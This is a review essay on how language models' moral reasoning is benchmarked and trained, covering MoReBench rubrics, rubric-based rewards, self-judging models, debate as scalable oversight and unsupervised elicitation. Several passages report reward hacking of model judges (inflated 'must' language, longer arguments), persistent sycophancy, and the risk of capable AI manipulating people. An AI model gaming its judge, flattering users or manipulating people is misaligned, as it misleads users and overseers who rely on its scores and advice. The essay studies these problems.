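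Chiu and colleagues also asked experts to write careful arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts to argue for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 53 and 55, so the rubrics did not favour either side. Both scores are well below the models' average of 72.3, but the models' answers were longer and covered more dilemmas, so we can't conclude that the models reason better than philosophers. A rubric with 20 or more criteria rewards an answer for mentioning many considerations, whereas a philosopher might spend 500 words on the two that matter most.

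### Weak models or narrow rubrics?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates the models, because a model might know that the expedition's funding is at risk and still leave this out of its advice. They therefore had models write rubrics, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. A much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, scored 81.2% with its rubrics and 54.4% with its answers.

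This shows that models can list the considerations philosophers think are relevant, but deciding how much each one matters is harder. Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained many points the experts had missed. Most were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count them as moral considerations.

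They also objected to the experts' wording. The experts had been told to write criteria that apply to most good answers, not to one line of argument. But the expedition rubric, for example, gives 3 points for acknowledging that Maya seems to want to continue, which an excellent answer might not mention. GPT-5.4 examined the 11,450 public criteria and proposed more general wording for those that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposals. The revision changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

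More general criteria are usually easier to meet, so we would expect scores to rise whether or not the old criteria were mistaken. Epoch AI's reviewers could check FrontierMath by working through its problems, but nobody can test the new wording that way. Deciding whether a moral criterion was too narrow requires judging what a good answer needs. Here models made that judgment, and a model also graded the answers.

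The models' scores also differ less under the new criteria. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Perhaps small models reason about ethics as well as large ones, or the criteria now test something easy. Zhu and Lazar say that rubrics like these cannot test whether an answer's recommendation fits the rest of its argument.

### Moral language and moral choices

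Rubrics may also reward models for sounding thoughtful. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and had another model assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers. It placed 86% of them in the top two stages, where only about 20% of human reasoning falls. The average stage differed by only a third of a stage between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring dilemmas.

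Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This finding is less convincing, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, people at any stage can argue for or against a man stealing a drug that could save his wife. But the models' uniform language is a good reason to be cautious about high scores, because a rubric that gives points for mentioning dignity and competing duties will reward models that mention them whatever the question.

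An experiment by Chiu and colleagues suggests that a model's reasoning affects its choice, rather than only justifying a choice already made. When they replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite conclusion, the models changed their choices 81% to 92% of the time. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, the models changed it at most 10% of the time. But the models also went along with almost any competent argument they were given, which is worrying if people rely on them for advice.

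### Training on the rubrics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned the MoReBench rubrics into a training reward. For an answer y to a dilemma x, let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let jᵢ be 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r(x, y) = (Σ wᵢjᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over positive weights) − (Σ |wᵢ|jᵢ / Σ |wᵢ|, over negative weights).

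The full rubric for the expedition has positive criteria worth 45 points in total and two negative ones worth 6. An answer that earns 36 of the positive points and meets neither negative criterion gets a reward of 36/45 − 0/6 = 0.8. If the same answer also said that a leader must always turn back when a climber falls ill, the judge should count this as a claim that one option is universally correct, and the reward would drop to 36/45 − 3/6 = 0.3.

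Under MoReBench's scoring, the extra sentence would lower the answer's score only from 82 to 76. The training reward penalizes it as much as leaving out half of what the experts wanted to see, because it divides the negative points by their own small total. Someone who believes that leaders must always turn back would say the second answer is better.

Using GPT-5 as the judge throughout training would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues had it grade a collection of answers and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its grades. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main dilemmas and 69% of the time on a smaller set that asks for reasoning within a particular moral theory, such as Kant's.

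They then trained other models much as developers train models on mathematics. With the best training method, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the main dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67. It rose just as much on the theory dilemmas, from 0.45 to 0.76, even though the judge was much less reliable there.

The meaning of these gains depends on who graded the final answers. Zhang and colleagues don't say, although their introduction suggests that it was the small judge they used for training. They also don't describe keeping any dilemmas out of training for a later test, and no person graded the answers. If the same judge gave the rewards and the final scores, the gains show that the model learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Some of the improvement may be real, since the untrained model probably missed obvious considerations. But if the judge wrongly gives credit for certain phrases,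 learning to use them would also raise the model's scores.

A second judge or new dilemmas would help separate these possibilities. The best test would be to have experts compare answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. That would show whether the experts preferred the new answers, but not whether the advice was right.

### Why the answers came out alike

Because people can defend different answers to moral questions, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these questions need a training method that preserves variety. They compared methods that only maximize reward with FlowRL, which is designed to preserve many good answers. FlowRL did no better. When they plotted highly rewarded answers by meaning, the answers to moral dilemmas were clustered more tightly than the solutions to mathematics problems.

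In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a good review of a poor dress. The paper prints six answers from models trained in three different ways. All six list the considerations, set out the pros and cons of two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

The researchers conclude that standard training methods can work for moral reasoning without special effort to encourage variety. They limit this conclusion to the kind of reward they used, which matters because rewards differ in what they score. A program that checks a mathematics answer usually reads only the last line, so an algebraic solution and a geometric one both earn full marks. A rubric also scores the reasoning. If it gives points for naming both sides and takes them away for absolute claims, the highest-scoring answers will resemble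 each other. A blogger who reasoned only that lying is always wrong would score badly, even though she also wrote an honest review.

So the clustering may be better evidence about the rubrics than about ethics. It also suggests that if many people took advice from a model trained this way, they would hear the same compromise, in much the same words, on questions where the experts who wrote the rubrics disagree with each other.

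### A model that judges its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tried to do without rubrics for individual dilemmas. They took dilemmas from four classic novels and wrote each one as a situation and two duties in a form that a logic program could check. The program tested whether the character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The check rules out easy compromises, but the researchers point out that it cannot express whether one duty outweighs the other.

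Gemma-4 4B, a small model, then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the point of view of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared the arguments in pairs and chose the better one in each. It saw every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training favoured the arguments that won most often.

The researchers first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. For about two thirds of the pairs, it gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument people preferred. When people strongly preferred one argument, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time.

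After training, they tested the model on questions from other sources:

| Test | Before | After | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | The model's own two verdicts |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | Its verdicts on two versions of one conflict |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | The reply with a model's opinion of whether it should have questioned the framing |
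| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% | The answer with the moral that people attached to the fable |

The model had become more decisive. It changed its verdict less than half as often when the options swapped places, and it gave far fewer indirect replies to people asking for advice. But it was just as *sycophantic* as before, telling people what they wanted to hear. It might take Anna's side if she described her broken promise, and her friend's side if the friend described the same events. It also became slightly more willing to accept the user's view of a situation, and slightly worse at fables.

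The drop on fables was small, but chance variation among the questions would not easily explain it. The researchers trained the model only once in each setup, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Two further runs, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave the same overall pattern.

Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt made the verdicts even steadier without any training. The untrained model then changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time and sided with the narrator 26.8% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

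The researchers conclude that consistency is not validity. A model that always sided with the older person in a dispute would never change its verdict when the options swapped places, but its judgments could still be wrong. Siding with both parties is another kind of inconsistency, which we can detect without knowing who was in the wrong. A judgment counts as valid here if it withstands the user's premises and matches the fable's reference moral, which was written by people.

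In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant stores food all summer and refuses to share it with the hungry grasshopper in winter. The traditional moral is to prepare for the future. A model that chose "help those in need, even if they were foolish" would get the fable's intended lesson wrong, though it might be right about how the ant should have behaved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that each of these tests carries its own moral assumptions, and say they do not treat their model's verdicts as moral ground truth.

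### Satisfying a judge and satisfying a checker

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. It happens with mathematical checkers too, as with the model that learned to write "python", but it's much harder to prevent or even recognise when the reward comes from a judge.

The model picked up the judge's stylistic preferences in training. Its arguments came to use "must" and "should" more often and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Of the style features the researchers tracked, the judge's rewards most strongly favoured words like "must". The model used this tone whichever moral theory it had to argue from, including Kantianism and utilitarianism, and mostly kept it when the dilemmas came from a different source.

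The researchers had expected one kind of reward hacking. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the researchers deducted points from any argument that was long compared with the other seven in its group. The deduction cancelled the judge's preference, but the average argument still grew from 780 words to 1,078. If all eight arguments get longer together, none is long for its group, so none loses points.

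Training also changed the judge, because it was the same model, whereas a proof checker's kernel stays fixed while a model learns to write proofs for it. The model became steadier as an adviser, but its judging became less steady. Before training, it failed to settle on a winner in 33.5% of the pairs that people had rated. After training, it failed in 47.3%, mostly because its preference depended on the order of the arguments.

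Testing a judge before training gives limited protection. Gemma's agreement with people was an average over human-written arguments, but training produces new kinds of argument and favours whichever ones the judge overrates. The judge's overall preference most closely matched its assessment of rhetoric on the human arguments, but on the model's own arguments it matched rhetoric least and the handling of opposing views most. The second pattern seems better, but nobody could have predicted it from the first. A proof checker's kernel, by contrast, has to be right about every file, and the proofs people have written about some Lean checkers cover every file, including those written to deceive the checker.

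People also agree about what counts as exploiting a kernel, because nobody defends a proof of False. Some tricks that work on judges are just as obvious, such as outputs that consisted only of "Thought Process:". But an argument that uses "must" more often may be a trick or an improvement, because some dilemmas have a clear answer and call for firm advice. To tell whether the model was too firm about a particular dilemma, we would have to work out what the character ought to do, which is the question we wanted the judge to answer.

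### Errors that no score would show

Suppose researchers had built a benchmark like MoReBench in the United States in the 1850s, with the same instructions and care. In one dilemma, a woman in Ohio finds a man who has escaped from slavery hiding in her barn, and she must decide whether to shelter him or report him.

MoReBench instructs experts to penalise advice that is illegal or harmful. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, hiding the man was a crime, so an expert could reasonably give −3 to any answer that recommended it. Another expert might add a criterion for recognising that slavery is wrong, but the reviewer would have to remove it if a substantial portion of the country's moral philosophers rejected that claim, as many did.

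The rest of the project could go well, and the model would still advise the woman, clearly and consistently, to hand the man over. Two experts might agree closely when they graded the same answers, and a judge might agree with them just as closely. Training could raise the model's score from 0.37 to 0.67. The model might give the same verdict whichever option came first, take the same side whether the woman or the slaveholder told the story, and choose the accepted moral for every fable in the schoolbooks.

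None of the measurements in these experiments would reveal the mistake, because they all compare the model with itself, with another model, or with what people of the time believed. A reader today would see it at once, but only by making a moral judgment that the people who wrote the rubric had not made.

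## Candidate checks for moral claims, measured against proof

The model trained on an 1850s rubric would have kept its mistake because every test compared its advice with something that people already believed. A proof checker makes no such comparison. This is one of five properties that make proof a good verifier:

- *Independence*: the verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. Lean gives the same result to someone who doubts the Riemann Hypothesis as to someone who believes it.
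- *Cheapness*: checking an answer is easier than finding one. The Riemann Hypothesis was open for 167 years, and people confirmed Alpöge's proof in a day.
- *Neutrality*: people with opposed interests reach the same verdict. Heawood's map cost Kempe a famous theorem, and Kempe accepted it.
- *Resistance to persuasion*: charm, reputation and fluent writing do not help a bad answer pass.
- *Coverage*: the check gives a verdict on many of the questions that people dispute.

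Proof has all five when the question is whether a theorem follows from given axioms. For moral claims, we could check whether our judgments fit together, whether people who start far apart come to agree, whether a method gives the right answer in cases nobody disputes, or how people fare when they live by a principle. AI researchers have also proposed having AI systems debate in front of a judge, and choosing the labels that a language model can best predict from one another.

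| Check | Independence | Cheapness | Neutrality | Resists persuasion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof from given axioms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence among judgments | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Calibration on agreed cases | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Convergence | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Results in practice | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
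| Debate before a judge | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mutual predictability | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Coherence

Logic can show that someone's moral beliefs conflict, as it did with Parfit's three populations, whatever anyone thinks of the beliefs. It does not settle which belief to give up, so an eloquent critic may persuade people to drop the one that conflicts with her theory. Logic also rarely decides between rival moral theories, because most of them are internally consistent.

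Reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency, because principles must also explain particular judgments, but it still starts from opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis, who thought that our intuitions "are simply opinions" and that our philosophical theories are too.

This need not be a defect. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, describes reflective equilibrium as ordinary scientific method under a new name. Scientists also build a theory to fit their observations, and reject some observations as noise or explain them away. He thinks the trouble is with the observations that reflective equilibrium relies on.

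### Calibration

Cummins compares intuitions with a telescope. Before we trust a telescope's view of the Moon, we can point it at a distant mountain, then walk there and see whether the mountain looks the same. A match gives us a reason to trust the telescope about places we can't visit, and a mismatch may show us how it distorts things. He argues that we can't do this with intuitions, because we can check them only against other intuitions. If we had another route to the answers, we would not need the intuitions.

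Ernest Sosa replied that this standard is too strict, since we cannot check our senses as a whole without using them either. That is true, but one sense can contradict another. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and we can learn from this when not to trust our eyes.

Mathematicians can check intuitions in a similar way. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan began sending G. H. Hardy formulas with almost no proofs. Mathematicians have since proved most of his claims and refuted others, including some about primes, so we know roughly how far to trust his intuition and on which subjects.

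The nearest moral equivalent is to test a person or a program on cases that nobody disputes. The test is easy to run, and a persuasive speaker can't change answers fixed in advance. But those answers are moral judgments too, and rival theories can all pass, since they all condemn acts like burning babies for fun. We trust the telescope on objects beyond the mountain partly because we understand lenses and know that they work the same way at night. Nobody has a comparable account of why someone who judges easy moral cases correctly should also judge hard ones correctly.

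Sarah McGrath raises the same problem about people in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We take an expert's word about medicine or the weather, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an expert said so. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, so it is unclear why we shouldn't defer to them. One answer is that we can't tell who they are. Someone who knows no meteorology can still identify a good forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather, but there is no such independent check on a moral expert.

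*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the oddness instead to relying on someone who is no better placed than we are. The two explanations fit together, since without a check we have little reason to think anyone is better placed. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, so people who hold different theories may recognise different experts.

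### Convergence

Agreement is more impressive when people started far apart. Suppose one person thinks the odds are 99 to 1 against a claim, and another thinks they are 99 to 1 in favour. They then see ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, each piece multiplies both people's odds in favour by 3, so all ten multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The doubter now thinks the odds are about 596 to 1 in favour, and the believer thinks they are nearly 6 million to 1.

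They converge because they agreed from the start about how strongly each piece of evidence counts. Moral philosophers often disagree about this. Some take the surgeon's case as strong evidence against the view that we should do the most good, while Peter Singer might take it as evidence that our reactions mislead us. Two people who read such cases in opposite ways will move further apart as they discuss more of them.

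Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, suspects in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that this difference is fundamental. He thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar practices in science and mathematics than in ethics, where our way of extending concepts to new cases may depend on quirks of human psychology. He says we can find out where people's moral views converge, but whether those views are right is a separate question. McGrath has argued that moral realists need not expect even rational and fully informed people to converge. If so, a failure to converge would not refute a moral claim either.

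This test checks for agreement between people whose interests conflict, so it does well on neutrality. But it relies entirely on opinion, it may take centuries, and a persuasive movement or a conquering army can also produce agreement. It doesn't help with a live dispute, because the people involved have not yet converged.

### Results in practice

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defended a more empirical test in a 1991 article about John Stuart Mill, who had recommended "experiments in living". Mill's father brought him up on Bentham's theory that only pleasure is good in itself. At 20 Mill fell into a depression he could not understand in the theory's terms, and reading poetry helped him recover. Anderson argues that Mill rightly treated this experience as evidence against Bentham, and that it led him to distinguish higher pleasures from lower ones.

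This is the closest ethics comes to an observation overturning a theory. Mill had not wanted the theory to fail, and he was surprised by how his own life went. But he still had to judge that his life was going badly, and someone with a different idea of a good life might have blamed overwork rather than the theory.

Larger experiments have the same difficulty. Before Britain ended slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would not work. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar production fell sharply. The planters called this a failure, but an abolitionist could reply that the purpose of emancipation was to let people leave. Events refuted a factual prediction that had supported a moral view, which matters because many moral views rest on such predictions. But each side still had to decide whether to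 judge emancipation by sugar production or by the freed people's farms.

The experiments are also slow and expensive, we should not run some of them at all, and they cannot settle cases such as the surgeon's.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have found the answer alone decides which system won.

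Suppose a judge who can multiply only single digits must decide whether 8,051 is prime. One system says that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and its opponent denies this. The first system splits the product into 83 × 90 = 7,470 and 83 × 7 = 581, and the opponent must say which part is wrong. If it picks the second, the first system splits 581 into 80 × 7 = 560 and 3 × 7 = 21, which the judge can check. If the first system had lied about the product, it would eventually have to defend an error the judge could catch, such as 3 × 7 = 22.

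Debaters could narrow down Anna's case too, but once they agreed on the facts, the judge would still have to use moral judgment to decide whether the stranger's need excused her. So debate can be very useful for resolving factual disagreements, but the reliability of the final verdict depends on the judge.

The experiments have had mixed results even when a right answer exists. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about a story that they could not read in full, while debaters quoted passages from it. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single adviser argued for one answer and was assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With AI systems, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is not a significant difference. The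 AI debaters were bad at finding useful passages, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many of them had firm opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. This is encouraging for neutrality, though the size of the effect depended on the judges' prior beliefs.

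Debate helps less reliably when the judge has all the information but less ability than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that the benefit of debate over asking the judge directly depends on the type of task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems that a program could mark, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where it failed, the judges checked much less when they had a critic. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, without any rebuttals.

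*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that results from AI judges may not carry over to people. This matters for training because only AI judges are cheap enough to evaluate every attempt.

Persuasion can also mislead a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. An opponent should reduce this danger, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a judge was harder to exploit when models trained by debating. But the models' accuracy levelled off below what training with a real checker could achieve. The researchers think that models trained this way will learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts what they can do.

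These experiments measured success against known answers: the text of a story, established facts about a disease, or the output of a program. A common design uses a non-expert, an AI system and a human expert whose answers serve as the reference. Nobody can fill the expert's role for a disputed moral question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective and moral questions, but acknowledges that its design could not measure the judge's accuracy. It measured persuasion instead, and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own prior views. The judge's prior beliefs also played a significant part.

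Even for factual questions, accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues for measuring how much more a procedure rewards an AI system for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge. This is the right measure for a training method, but a researcher still has to know the truth to calculate it.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the judge. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that make the most sense together. Its score for a set of labels is

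U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I,

where yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, they add up to −2.77, so the search prefers the first set. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling everything "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

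The paper illustrates the score with four claims. Two compare lying with honesty, each calling a different one more harmless, and two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Judging honesty and correct code more harmless is consistent, but so is judging lying and cheating more harmless. The first set of judgments scores higher because the model has learned from human writing what people mean by "harmless".

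With this method, a model trained on its own labels did almost as well as one trained on correct labels, both at judging solutions to school mathematics problems (77.0% accuracy against 78.1%) and on a test of common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%). At judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on individual people's labels. The reference answer for this last task was the majority vote of four people.

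It fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended idea. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better, and the model did no better than guessing.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied the method to morality in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Its labels matched the reference labels at least 81% of the time on 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. One small model's score rose from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, but only from 49% to 60% on the part about which outcome is more pleasant. The researchers conclude that pretrained models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning.

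A more cautious reading is that the models know what people say about morality. The reference labels for the everyday judgments record crowdworkers' opinions, and ETHICS leaves out ambiguous cases, in some parts keeping only those on which at least four of five annotators agreed. So the 96% is agreement with English-speaking annotators on questions they did not dispute. In another test, denying that some group had a human right counted as an error, and the method cut the error rate from about 12% to 4.1%. But some of the statements described the present, so a model that denied that homeless people "are equal before the law" might have been accurately describing how courts treat them.

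Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, provide the most telling evidence about disputed questions, though their aim was to build models that could represent different groups. They named a group in the prompt and let the method find the labels. On American political surveys, with Democrats, Republicans and independents as the groups, the resulting examples gave 81.9% accuracy in predicting a group's majority answers, compared with 81.0% for examples taken from the real survey. When they scrambled the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, performance dropped by about eight points.

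So coherence is a real signal, but it leads to whichever outlook the prompt names. The method worked for both Democrats and Republicans because the views within each group predict one another well, and it did not help with independents. If the prompt described an American slaveholder of the 1850s, a model that had read enough of the period's writing would probably produce a coherent set of labels for him too.

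Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods, including one similar to Wen's that needs less computation and gives similarly accurate labels. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. They hoped the methods would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, in which case nearly all the variation in a method's scores would come from the mathematics. If a method were equally confident about both, half the variation would come from the mathematics. For every method that lacked full supervision, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation.

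They also found that mentioning a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy on mathematics by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' claims were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead. The researchers could see these failures because they had the answers. They warn that where nobody has the answers, people using such a method might not notice a problem until it failed badly.

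*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. The search uses no labels, but it measures coherence with a model trained on an enormous amount of text, so the process is partly supervised. That text is a good source for mathematics because people have checked much of what they wrote, but the model's measure of moral coherence comes from opinions that nobody has been able to check.

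### Three views of the gap

No candidate check is both independent of existing moral opinions and able to produce a verdict on most moral questions. Debate and mutual predictability can be applied to any question, but the verdict comes from the judge's opinion or from the opinions in a model's training data. Coherence and practical results are partly independent of such opinions, but they leave most moral disputes unresolved.

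One view is that the analogy with mathematics fails at this point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has warned for years that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy". He argues that this could happen because training an AI system takes huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, which philosophy lacks, and because we poorly understand how philosophers make progress, a subject he calls metaphilosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he reports making little progress on the subject himself and asks why almost nobody else is working on it. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses the danger that the wisdom of AI systems will lag behind their ability in mathematics, science and programming.

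Carlsmith agrees that ethics may be harder than other subjects where feedback is scarce. We can't check a forecast about 2040 today, but we can grade the same forecaster on last year's predictions. Ethics has no older questions with independently confirmed answers. The training experiments fit this worry, since models that rewarded their own majority answers without an answer key drifted away from the truth in mathematics. But Dai's argument is about how quickly and reliably machines will learn philosophy, and it doesn't show that they can't learn it from human writing, which is also where they learned much of their mathematics.

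Clarke-Doane's work suggests a second view, that the comparison between mathematics and morality breaks down later than it seems to, because mathematicians have no verifier for their axioms either. The case for large cardinals would score poorly on the same five properties, because it relies on experts' sense of which consequences are plausible. So anyone who rejects moral claims only because nothing verifies their starting points should also have doubts about much of set theory.

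This is a good reply to a skeptic, but it does not help someone who hopes that machines will learn values. The machines succeeded at the part of mathematics that has a verifier, using axioms that people had already chosen. Their success is little evidence that they could choose axioms well, which is what we most need help with in ethics.

A third view is that a partial check may be enough. Carlsmith argues that before we build powerful AI, we need to take the next few steps well, but we don't need to settle every philosophical question or even know how we would settle it. We can see without sophisticated philosophy that an AI system should not kill people, lie about its motives or copy itself out of its developers' control. When a well-behaved system is unsure about something subtler, it can often ask us. So he suggests first building systems that avoid the obvious disasters, then using them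 to work on the finer questions.

His aim is also more modest than finding moral truth. He wants AI systems to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse, and he leaves open whether any way is objectively correct. If none is, people's considered judgments could determine the answer, as a jury's vote determines the verdict. But we would have to choose whose judgments count, and Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend the same values differently.

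The training experiments in mathematics give this view some support, since a small share of reference answers kept one model from collapsing. But the problems with reference answers were of the same general kind as those without. In ethics, the cases we can agree on are the familiar ones, and Carlsmith thinks philosophy matters to AI mainly because we use it to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. One of his examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments.

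Dai and Carlsmith differ most over timing. Dai thinks that if people paused AI development, it would be better to resume only after working out how to build philosophically competent systems. Carlsmith expects that people will be able to correct most philosophical mistakes, as they have corrected many in the past, though some of these mistakes may do great harm.

He makes an important exception for manipulation. A system much more capable than we are could influence us in ways we don't understand, and deciding which of these count as manipulation takes the kind of judgment we have no way to check. We can't wait for better systems to help us answer this question, because we will be talking to those systems while we work on it, and one that manipulated us could also affect whether we noticed.
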